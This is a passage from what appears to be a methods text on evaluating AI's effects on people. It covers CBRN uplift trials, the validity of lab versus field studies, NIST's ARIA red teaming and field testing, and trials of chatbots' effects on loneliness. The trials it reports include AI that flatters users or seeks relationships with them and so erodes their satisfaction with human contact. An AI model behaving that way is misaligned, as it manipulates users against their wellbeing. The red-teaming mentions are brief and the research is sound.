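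A determined attacker could differ from a paid volunteer in ways that make AI more useful. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and did not let them study at home or ask anyone for help. An attacker might spend months learning to get better answers, or might already have some training. But the volunteers also had advantages that an attacker would lack: a working laboratory, the necessary materials, models without safety filters, and no need for secrecy. It isn't obvious which set of differences matters more, so the trial's 5.2% is a poor estimate of an attacker's chances.

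Lack of motivation could also reduce the difference between the groups, since an AI can't help someone who has stopped trying. In this trial, 25 people (13 in the AI group and 12 in the control group) left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures. Among the 128 who stayed, 79.7% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without it succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is more relevant to determined people, but it is weaker evidence that AI caused the difference, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

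### Newer trials and written plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. People without expert knowledge wrote plans for invented attacks using either an AI model or an ordinary search engine, and experts rated the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological weapons.

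Gupta and colleagues set their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. They also separated help with writing a plan from help with improving one. The evidence on improvement is weaker, because they compared people's first plans with the same people's revisions a day later, and no group revised its plans without AI. The gap between the computer and laboratory results in biology also suggests that people who can write a convincing plan for an attack may still be far from able to carry it out.

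*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, argues that uplift trials should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing whether uplift exists, because nobody currently needs a yes-or-no answer. Descriptions are more useful for finding out why beginners fail. But Gupta and colleagues point out that the major AI developers have tied their release decisions to risk thresholds. A company can't tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold without estimating how much it helps, and an estimate from ten people will be very imprecise.

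### How quickly the results go out of date

Four leading models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The researchers added two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as they were released in the second half of the trial. This kept participants' access close to what a real user would have, but it means the result is for a changing mixture of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using the same model version throughout, which gives a clear result for one model, though people may soon stop using it.

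Results about medicine are often even more out of date. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analysed 11,628 publications, of which only 84 were randomised trials. Among the trials that named a model in the title or abstract, the median time between the model's release and the trial's publication was 21 months. Half of these trials did not specify the model's version.

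Bin Tareaf and colleagues think that trials test outdated models more because of which model researchers choose than because trials take time. Of the trials that named a model, 62% tested a family that its developer no longer updated. The rest were about as current as other kinds of study, though there were only 22 of them. Researchers could choose the newest model when they register a trial, or design the trial so that they can rerun it with a different model.

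Evidence that a model helps beginners with dangerous work stays relevant for as long as people can use that model, but a finding that it doesn't help is weak evidence about its successor, which may be better at explaining a failed experiment or prompting users for a photograph. Hong and colleagues' null result was already about half a year old when they published it, and by December 2026 the models it described were well over a year old. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only a small change if someone repeated the trial in 2026, with a median prediction that 7% of people with AI would succeed, but they had badly misjudged the first trial.

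The control group's result should stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed about what beginners could do in a laboratory with only the internet, and now they can compare later results with the control group's 6.6%. A new trial would still need its own control group, because its participants may be more skilled and the internet will have changed.

The METR article proposes new trials about every six months, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. Each trial would show whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, but most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. The article notes that the plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model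 to their own computers.

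## Why behaviour in a study can differ from behaviour in life

Suppose a company adds a label to its chatbot telling users to check answers about medicines. Researchers bring people into a quiet room, show everyone the same wrong answer, and show the label to a random half. If people with the label catch the error more often, the label probably caused the difference. But the label may help less at home, where people might be tired or in pain when they ask about medicines and might have scrolled past it many times before.

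A sceptic could turn this into a general argument against controlled studies:

1. To isolate one cause, researchers have to keep everything else the same.
2. Real use consists partly of that "everything else", such as pain, hurry, habit and a relative in the next room.
3. An experiment therefore measures the effect under conditions in which nobody lives.
4. So an experiment can't show what the effect will be in ordinary life.

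### Precision, realism and generality

In a 1995 text (excerpted in Mutlu's lecture slides, *Methodological Choices*), the psychologist Joseph McGrath named three things that researchers want: precise measurement and control, a realistic setting, and findings that apply to many people. These correspond roughly to internal, ecological and external validity. Whatever researchers do to increase one tends to reduce the other two.

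| Method | What it does best | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Precision | It intrudes on the situation and narrows the range of people to whom the findings apply |
| Field study | Realism | It measures less precisely and covers few populations |
| Sample survey | Generality | It takes behaviour out of context and leaves outside influences uncontrolled |

McGrath concluded that no study can maximise all three aims, and that every method has its own flaws. *Validity and the Research Process* (Brinberg and McGrath, 1985) adds that compromises between such aims tend to do well on two and badly on the third.

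A study cannot maximise both realism and control, but most studies are far from either maximum. For example, replacing an invented charity with a real one makes a persuasion experiment more realistic without weakening the comparison between groups. Researchers can therefore ask whether each artificial feature gives them any control or is there only for convenience.

### What is wrong with the argument

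Researchers can let other conditions vary as long as nothing else differs systematically between the groups, so the first premise is false as stated. Random assignment achieves this by spreading tired and alert people across both groups. The company could assign its label at random to people using the chatbot at home. However, people's circumstances vary more at home, which makes the results noisier. The number of participants needed rises with the square of the variation in results, so twice the variation requires four times as many people.

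A laboratory study leaves out parts of everyday life, but only some of these omissions will change the effect being studied. Google's eye-screening AI, for example, stayed accurate when it moved into Thai clinics, but it became slower. If people in a study accept a false answer because it is fluent and they know nothing that contradicts it, they will probably do the same at home. If they accept it because a researcher gave them only 15 minutes, they may not accept it at home.

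When a study's conditions change how people behave, researchers can sometimes tell in which direction. If a study makes people more careful than usual and they still miss most errors, they will probably miss at least as many in everyday life. But this reasoning works only if all the important biases point the same way. The programmers who missed 61% of a coding agent's planted defects may have been unusually wary because the agent failed so often, but they may also have been less careful because they knew their code would never bill a real gym member. The rate in real work could therefore be higher or lower than 61%.

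An experimental result applies to ordinary life only if the factors missing from the experiment would not change the effect, and researchers need separate evidence for that.

### Bank customers and a missing picture

Researchers in computer security have looked for such evidence because many of their studies ask people to protect a password that isn't theirs. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether this changes behaviour. They recruited 67 customers of one bank, nearly all students, from around Harvard University. Each customer of the bank chose a picture, which the bank displayed above the password box at every login. The bank told customers not to enter their password if the picture was missing, because the site might be fake.

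The researchers had each person sit alone in a classroom and use a laptop to do five small banking tasks, such as looking up the date of their last statement. Over the last three tasks, they gave increasingly obvious signs of an attack. They first removed the browser's signs of a secure connection, then replaced the customer's picture with a notice about an upgrade, and finally showed a full-page warning that advised against continuing.

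Nineteen people played a doctor with an invented account. Another 20 played the same doctor, but their instructions added that he wanted to protect his password. The other 28 used their own accounts. The number of participants falls from row to row because the researchers excluded people whose behaviour they could not confirm.

| Entered the password despite | Role-players | Role-players told about security | People using their own accounts |
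|---|---|---|---|
| No signs of a secure connection | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| No picture | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| A full-page warning | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 |

The picture failed to protect 23 of the 25 people (92%) who had their own money at stake. Because the sample is so small, the true failure rate among similar customers could be from about 74% to 99%, but even 74% would be a poor result for a security measure.

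Schechter and colleagues counted how many signs of attack each person ignored before refusing to log in. The role-players, taken together, behaved less securely than people who used their own accounts and so were at personal risk, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037). However, this comparison combines the two role-playing groups. The fairest test of role-playing alone compares the first group with the third, since neither was told anything about security. That difference was not significant (p = 0.184).

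The result also depends on three people in the own-account group whom the researchers excluded at the last step. All three said they had continued past the warning, but the software had recorded no password from them. If they were right, 44% of that group would have continued instead of 36%, and the gap with the role-players (63%) would shrink by almost a third.

Role-playing probably makes people less careful, but the study is too small to show by how much. The gap between role-players and people with something to lose also differed by sign. It was zero for the secure connection, 8 percentage points for the picture and 27 for the warning page. People who don't notice a danger won't be more careful just because they have something to lose. Researchers therefore can't correct every role-playing study by the same amount.

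### Were participants obeying the experimenter?

In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, Andrew Patrick (2007) praised the study but argued that it exaggerated how often people ignore warnings in real life. Part of his criticism concerned demand characteristics, cues from which participants work out what a study is about and change their behaviour accordingly. The researchers had used flyers to invite people to "help make online banking better", then gave them banking tasks in a university classroom. Participants who refused to log in would fail the task and might think they were spoiling the research.

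Patrick also pointed to obedience. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, many people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks to a stranger because an experimenter told them to. Patrick reasoned that people who will harm someone else in a laboratory will also risk their own bank details. The signs of attack became more serious one step at a time, and people may accept a large risk more readily after accepting smaller ones.

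The best evidence against this objection is in the study's results. When the full-page warning appeared, the participants were still in the same classroom with the same instructions, yet 14 of the 22 using their own accounts refused to go on. Obedience did not stop those 14 from protecting themselves once the danger was plain. Each participant was also alone, with a screen nobody else could read, although Patrick had assumed that an experimenter was probably in the room. This matters because far fewer people obeyed in Milgram's experiments when the experimenter left and gave orders by telephone.

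This doesn't fully answer the criticism. Someone who felt slightly uneasy about a missing picture might have stopped at home but continued in the study because they trusted Harvard to know what it was doing. Schechter and colleagues list biases in both directions. The university setting and the $25 fee may have made people feel safe or obliged to finish. On the other hand, people may have guessed that the study was about security, and nobody had to log in to pay a bill that day, as they might at home.

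Patrick's other complaint was that cautious people never took part. Three refused to sign the consent form because they were worried about their banking data, and five more said they had forgotten their login details, which Patrick suspected might be an excuse. A colleague of one of the researchers replied under the article that people do forget passwords, and that caring about privacy doesn't mean noticing a missing picture. Even if these people had taken part and refused to log in without the picture, most participants would still have entered their password: 82% (23 of 28) counting only the three who objected, or 70% (23 of 33) counting all eight.

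Obedience matters less to the comparison between role-players and people using their own accounts, because both groups were in the same building with the same researchers. It could distort the comparison only if it affected one group more than the other, which is possible because people using their own accounts had more reason to disobey.

### Browser warnings in the laboratory and at home

A few years later, researchers could compare such studies with records of ordinary browsing. *Alice in Warningland*, by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013), used data that Firefox and Chrome had collected from their users, covering more than 25 million warnings. The users had no experimenter to please and were using their own computers for their own purposes.

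In everyday browsing, users ignored far fewer warnings than laboratory studies had led many experts to expect. They continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings of malicious or fake websites and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's security certificate, the kind used in the bank study, but 70% of Chrome's.

Patrick's suspicion therefore looks right for some warnings. For certificate warnings, the laboratory figures (63% for role-players and 36% for people using their own accounts) fall between those for the two browsers. The 36% is close to Firefox's figure of a third, but this doesn't show that the own-account group was realistic, because the studies were years apart and used different warnings and different people. The two browsers also differed from each other by more than role-players differed from people with their own money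 at risk, so the design of a warning may matter more than the artificiality of the study.

The browser records are harder to interpret than the laboratory study because a certificate warning often appears when a harmless site is badly set up, so someone who continues past it may be making a sensible decision. In the bank study, every warning represented an attack, and continuing was always a mistake. The records also can't show whether Chrome's design caused its higher figure, because people had chosen their own browsers. Another possible reason for the difference is that Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, which spared its users some repeat warnings that they would probably have dismissed.

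### Imagined symptoms and borrowed tasks

Most studies of AI users resemble the bank study's role-playing groups. In trials of medical advice, including the Oxford one, people imagine having an illness. They may be less careful than real patients because a mistake can't hurt them. They also know only what is in the written scenario, whereas a real patient can answer if the chatbot asks whether the pain gets worse after eating. Real patients might therefore get better advice, but they might also be too frightened to read it properly. The scenario alone can't show which effect is larger.

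Assigned tasks also deprive participants of knowledge that helps people catch errors. Someone planning their own trip to Copenhagen knows their budget and will notice if a plan exceeds it, while a participant planning an invented trip has no real budget to check against. Participants who are paid for completing a task also have a reason to finish quickly, and they can't give up on the chatbot and ask someone, as many would at home. These conditions probably make people seem more reliant on AI than they are.

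A single session can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Schechter and colleagues noted that few of their participants had seen the full-page warning before, because the browser that used it was not yet in final release. They expected that people who saw it often might become complacent. Users could also become complacent about a label on a chatbot's answers, and an hour-long experiment would not reveal this.

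The lack of stakes is the most general problem, and its effect probably depends on whether people can see the danger. In the bank study, personal risk made no difference when the sign of danger was too subtle to notice, but it may have made a large difference when the sign filled the screen. If AI is similar, raising the stakes will make people check answers that look suspicious but do little to help them catch errors that look right. This is a guess from one small study of a different technology, but researchers could test it by planting both kinds of error in an AI's answers.

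### NIST's "field testing"

NIST, the US standards agency, tried to bring realistic use into AI evaluation with its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST put the applications through scripted tests, red teaming and what it called field testing. Human annotators then labelled 508 of the resulting dialogues.

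Each of the three scenarios represented a risk that NIST could not or would not test directly. An application that discussed TV series had to avoid revealing spoilers, which represented private, proprietary or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect people's diets, to test whether AI serves some groups worse than others. A travel planner had to avoid confidently stating falsehoods.

Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that substitutes for dangerous information, such as spoilers, remove the dangerous content but keep the way people try to get it. The substitution is reasonable for the red team, whose members tried to extract spoilers much as an attacker would try to extract a recipe for a weapon. It works badly for field testing, because those testers wanted the application to protect them from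 spoilers, whereas someone seeking dangerous information wants the protection to fail. The field test was closer to a study of unwanted exposure, such as a chatbot describing violence to someone who had asked it not to.

According to the instructions that NIST (2025) published with the pilot report, field testers first chatted about any topic they liked. Each scenario then began with "Suppose you want to" and a goal, such as planning a meal. Testers could choose their own TV series, diet or destination and continue for as long as they wanted. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

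The instructions also contained strong demand characteristics. NIST's *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* asked people to behave as they normally would, but also told them that the TV scenario evaluated whether they thought they had seen a spoiler, and that their input would help assess AI's risks. People who know this will probably look harder for spoilers than someone chatting about a series in everyday life.

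### When testers and annotators disagree

One purpose of field testing was to compare what people noticed with what the application had done. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three of the applications, based on 196 annotated sessions from all three kinds of testing and the opinions of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. (Far more people enrolled in red teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the number as 457.) The table below shows the annotators' and testers' scores for the field-testing sessions, from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The last column is recalculated from NIST's published scores for each question.

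| Application | Annotators | Testers, as published | Testers, recalculated as a mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| TV spoilers | 3.58 | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| Meal planner | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.46 |

If both groups' scores are means, testers are more lenient than annotators about all three applications, though only very slightly for the TV application. Testers seem to overlook problems with the travel and meal planners but judge the TV application more harshly when their median scores are compared with the annotators' scores, which are the mean of their answers to several questions.

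Annotators and testers also answered different questions. The annotators gave all three applications about 7.4 for irrelevant information, by far their worst score, but NIST didn't ask field testers about this. Without that item, the annotators' score for the travel planner falls to 2.34, almost the same as the testers' mean. The near-identical scores for three unrelated products suggest that the item reflects the annotators' standards more than the products.

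The answers to individual questions are more informative. Testers gave the TV application a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, while expert annotators scored it 3.26 for breaking its rules. The annotators may have found spoilers that testers missed, or they may have penalised the application for withholding harmless information, which the rules also forbade. Testers rated the application as only middling for helpfulness and completeness, so they may have noticed that it was too secretive and described the problem in their own terms.

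NIST warns that comparing the applications on these figures is not meaningful. The meal planner had a larger gap, scoring 6.30 in scripted tests but 2.03 with field testers. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed faults, that the application may have handled scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not have resembled real use. The last explanation is plausible, since one scripted prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

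### Was it a field study?

NIST's glossary defines field testing as people using applications in realistic settings. Other NIST documents use more cautious terms: "quasi-real world conditions" in the evaluation plan, "simulated real-world conditions" in the testers' orientation, and "controlled real-world conditions" in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024).

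NIST chose the application that ARIA's testers used and set when and for what purpose they used it, so the pilot was a test with set tasks rather than a field study. It was still fairly realistic, because a tester with a nut allergy could plan a meal around the allergy and knew better than any annotator whether the recipe was safe to eat. The results for the meal planner therefore have higher ecological validity than those of a study that uses invented illnesses.

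A company or regulator might take "field tested" to mean that an application had proved safe in ordinary life. NIST's pilot can show whether people notice certain faults when they have agreed to look at an application and comment on it, but not how often they encounter those faults at home or what they do next. NIST could have learned a little about what they do next by writing to testers a week later to ask whether they had cooked the meal. Some would not have replied and others would have misremembered, but their answers would still have been better evidence than predictions of whether they would cook it.

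### Adding realism and paying for it

Researchers can make most experiments more realistic and still compare randomly assigned groups. Each improvement has a cost.

- People can bring their own tasks, such as a contract they need to understand, while chance decides which version of the AI they use. Researchers then don't know in advance which answers are wrong, so an expert has to check each one. They also see private information. Schechter and colleagues limited this by recording whether people entered a password but not the password itself, and by asking only whether a figure from the account was odd or even.
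- The behaviour under test can be a small part of a larger job. Patrick proposed asking people to prepare an investment plan, for which they would have to log in to their bank along the way. To keep the purpose hidden, each person could log in only once, so testing three signs of attack would take about three times as many people. Researchers also have to mislead participants and explain themselves afterwards.
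- A bonus for correct answers gives people something to lose. It costs money, and it may make them more careful than they are at home, where nobody pays them to check.
- Researchers can measure the effect of role-playing by running the same study with and without it. Detecting a gap as large as the one at the bank's warning page (63% against 36%) would take about 50 people in each group. Detecting a gap half that size would take about 200.
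- Company records can show whether a laboratory result resembles ordinary use, as they did for browser warnings. Outsiders need the company's cooperation, and the records rarely show whether a user's decision was right.

Hiding the whole study from participants would eliminate demand characteristics. Schechter and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent students fake emails designed to obtain their login details, without asking for consent. When the email appeared to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger. Those figures are more believable than results from a classroom study, but many of the students felt angry and violated when they found out.

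None of these changes shows what happens once people are used to the label on a chatbot's answers. To find out, researchers have to let people use the product in their daily lives for weeks. Some participants will drop out, and the researchers can't control what participants do during that time.

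## Experiments in everyday life over days and weeks

Unlike field observers, researchers running a field experiment randomly assign people to conditions. They then study those people in their ordinary lives, often for weeks.

A company's A/B test is a field experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a live product. Users rarely know about the test, so the company can study a great many people who aren't trying to please an experimenter. But most A/B tests measure what matters to the business, such as clicks, subscriptions and time spent. If a warmer chatbot makes people send 10% more messages, that increase doesn't show whether they are happier or have stopped calling their friends. Researchers who study harm have to ask people about their lives outside the product, so they need participants' consent and have to keep them answering until the study ends.

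### Giving people AI or taking it away

Experiments that give people AI measure how the AI affects new users, or how a new kind of use affects existing ones. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a large experiment from CESifo, a network of economists. For 28 days, half of 12,365 French adults held personal conversations with chatbots while the other half lived as usual. The chatbot group ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

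The control group had no task, so part of the difference could come from spending time alone on an assignment, whatever it was. A smaller experiment covered by PsyPost gave every group a task. For two weeks, students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot built to be supportive, or kept a journal. Those who texted a person became less lonely, while those who texted the chatbot did not.

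A deactivation experiment measures AI's effect on people who already have habits built around it by having them stop using it. Researchers had already used this design to study Facebook. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Dora Zhao of Stanford University says her team chose it because "AI assistants were already quite common" and they wanted to study sustained use. Experiments on new users will also become harder as people who have never used AI become rare.

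The two designs may not give equal and opposite results. Someone who stopped asking a colleague for help two years ago may not start again within a fortnight, so a short break from AI could understate what it has changed. People may also make a special effort to fill an unusual break, which would overstate the change. And one person's break can't show what would happen if everyone stopped, because that person's friends and colleagues are still using AI.

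### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the US. All of them used it for at least 15 minutes a day, had done so for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI for 14 days and a control group of 319 to go without it for one day. The control group's short break was meant to disguise the study's purpose and keep dropout similar between the two groups.

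During the break, a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new messages, which let it detect ChatGPT use on a phone. The researchers relied on participants to report using other AI apps on their phones. Participants filled in five surveys, the first before the break and the last at its end. On eleven other days, they answered short questions about their mood, work and contact with people. The researchers surveyed them again two weeks after the break.

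Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of participants, while relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the control group. The changes are in standard deviations, which here measure how much people's answers varied before the break.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break | p-value |
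|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Social interactions each day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.58 |

An effect of 0.10 is small. If loneliness follows a bell curve, someone who had been lonelier than 50% of participants would end up lonelier than about 46%. The researchers found no significant change in people's emotional state or general well-being. They write in the abstract that the break significantly increased time spent socialising, but the average difference between the groups was not significant. The gap between the groups did widen significantly from day to day.

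Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces small exchanges between people. Participants described asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues when they could not ask ChatGPT. However, only 7.7% of the written answers from the two-week group mentioned turning to other people, while 42.3% described little or no change in their social lives. The surveys suggested that people who socialised more after one week were less lonely after two. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they assigned the break from ChatGPT but did not control how much people socialised.

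### How precise is the result?

A p-value of 0.028 for an effect of 0.099 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3. At the precision they achieved, an estimate had to reach about 0.09 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant estimate would be too high by three quarters or more.

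The main results also come from a different statistical model than the one the researchers registered in advance. They had planned to compare final scores after adjusting for first ones, but instead used all five surveys. Such changes are risky because researchers can, even unintentionally, settle on the model that gives a significant result. Zhao and colleagues disclosed the change and report that a version of the original analysis gave effects of similar size and direction. This is good evidence about the size of the effect but weaker evidence that it is significant, because a slightly less precise estimate could easily have a p-value above 0.05.

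### More of the control group dropped out

The final survey reached 85.9% of the two-week group but only 74.3% of the control group. Uneven attrition like this can undermine random assignment, because the people who remain in each group may no longer be alike. A demanding condition usually loses more people than an easy one. The reverse happened here, possibly because people could earn an $80 bonus for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day.

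A rough calculation shows how much uneven dropout could bias the result. If everyone who would finish the study in the control group would also finish it in the two-week group, then about 14% of the two-week group's finishers (11.7 / 85.9) are people who would have dropped out if assigned to the control group. If their loneliness fell by 0.3 standard deviations more than other people's, for reasons unrelated to AI, they would create a false effect of 0.04 (0.14 × 0.3). To create the whole effect of 0.10, the difference would have to be about 0.7. Uneven dropout could therefore account for some of the result but probably not all of it.

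Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout in two ways. Their main model includes the surveys that people completed before leaving, and a second analysis gives extra weight to finishers who resemble the people who left. Both work only if the researchers recorded whatever made people leave. For example, if some people in the control group stopped answering because they had made new friends and were busy, the control group would appear lonelier than it really was, and adjusting for age or past ChatGPT use would not correct that.

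Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which limits who the result applies to. They agreed to this before they were randomly assigned to groups, so it doesn't bias the comparison. Someone who would refuse the offer may be more dependent on AI than anyone in the study, and it's unclear whether a break would help them more. Participants with older ChatGPT accounts had larger reductions in loneliness, but those who used ChatGPT for longer each day did not.

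### From being told to stop to actually stopping

Like the trials that offered people AI, this one compared everyone by assigned group, so 0.10 is the effect of being told to stop using AI (the intention-to-treat effect). Of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished, 214 (81.4%) stayed off AI throughout.

These 214 may have more self-control or more friends to ask than other people, so researchers should not compare them directly with the control group. They can instead estimate the effect on people who comply by dividing:

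effect on compliers = effect of assignment / (share of treatment group that complied − share of control group that did the same)

If 81 people in every 100 stay off AI and each benefits by the same amount, while the other 19 gain nothing, the average benefit across all 100 is 0.81 times that amount. Assuming that nobody in the control group went two weeks without AI, the estimated effect on compliers is therefore 0.099 / 0.814, or about 0.12 standard deviations. If 5% of the control group had given up AI for the full two weeks on their own, the estimate would be 0.13. The 91.6% of controls who complied don't enter the formula because they complied with a different instruction.

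If researchers count everyone who dropped out of the two-week group as having broken the rules, only 214 of 306 people (70%) complied, and the estimated effect rises to 0.14. But the formula is only correct if people who broke the rules gained nothing. Zhao and colleagues counted a single message to ChatGPT as a violation, and someone who sent one on the thirteenth day had probably already received most of the benefit. If violators did benefit, the effect of a break is closer to the original 0.10.

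The effect of assignment is more useful to a clinic that wants to recommend breaks from AI, because some of its patients wouldn't stick to them either. The effect on compliers is more useful for learning how AI affects people.

### What participants knew and what they reported

Participants in the two-week group necessarily knew they were giving up AI, and they repeatedly answered survey questions about how many people they had met. The control group's one-day break may have made the study's purpose harder to guess, but participants in the second week of a break could probably have worked it out. If they expected to feel less lonely, they might have reported that even if it wasn't true. The lack of change in mood is some evidence against this, because people trying to give the expected answer would probably have reported feeling better in general.

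The self-reports are more doubtful after the break. Two weeks later, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group did (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, p < 0.001). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the usage data show a change in the same direction as the self-reports. But the margin of error for time spent is nearly eight times the estimate, so time spent could have fallen a lot or risen. People may also have cut down on other companies' assistants, which ChatGPT's data would not include, or they may have wanted to believe that their sacrifice had changed them.

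The same follow-up found a difference in loneliness of 0.16 (p = 0.016), compared with 0.10 during the break. Lasting changes in people's social lives could explain the increase, for example if someone got back into the habit of phoning a sister. But only 442 of the original 625 people answered, and the researchers used a different model, so the increase may not be real.

### Assigning different kinds of AI

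If everyone gets an AI and only its behaviour varies, researchers can keep participants from knowing which condition they are in, or at least what the alternatives are. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in a trial that accompanied their analysis of ChatGPT logs. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

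According to the abstract of another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the assigned conditions had no significant effects on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whatever their condition. This second finding is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may have used it more. To test the effect of amount, they would have had to assign different amounts of use, such as five minutes or an hour a day. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, which may be too little to change anyone's social life.

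In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to become the user's friend. Participants could not easily talk the AI out of its assigned manner, whereas they might have if the researchers had used only written instructions. Of those who began, 91.2% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between versions.

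On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet over the month, relationship-seeking AI left people sadder when each week's conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, each by 6 points. The moderately friendly version had the strongest effects, and the friendliest put some people off.

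Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction. Their behavioural measure supports this interpretation less clearly. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. On average, people with relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye, partly because many people with the coldest version did too.

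Relationship-seeking AI made no difference to emotional health, a combined measure of mood, anxiety and well-being. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This null result is much more informative than the one from the laboratory trial in biology, because the interval excludes even fairly small effects. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). The researchers suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that could have been spent on something more beneficial. But that interpretation relies on a comparison with a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

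An AI can also please people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. The researchers assigned each person to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged them, or no AI. Those assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters and did not know which kind it was.

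People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral AI (an effect of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent as much time with other people, but came closer to treating the AI as equal to friends and family when they wanted advice. Ibrahim and colleagues think that an AI that understands people without effort makes human company seem worse by comparison.

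The researchers had registered satisfaction with social contact as an exploratory outcome. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral versions. They found no significant difference in whether people felt understood by others, how humble they were about their own opinions or how favourably they rated themselves.

They had also chosen topics where flattery would be risky, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral AI was unusually neutral because a second step removed any affirming language from its replies. The results therefore show what effects strong sycophancy can have in conversations where flattery is risky. An ordinary chatbot used for ordinary questions would probably have a smaller effect.

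### Following companion users for a year

None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. They did not assign participants to experimental conditions.

People who used companions more intensively at follow-up, or confided in them more, reported lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being a year earlier. Less time with other people statistically explained most of the link, but the differences were small. Each standard deviation increase in intensity of use went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time, and each standard deviation of in-person time went with about 0.14 higher well-being, so reduced in-person time accounts for a well-being difference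 of only about 0.02 (0.17 × 0.14).

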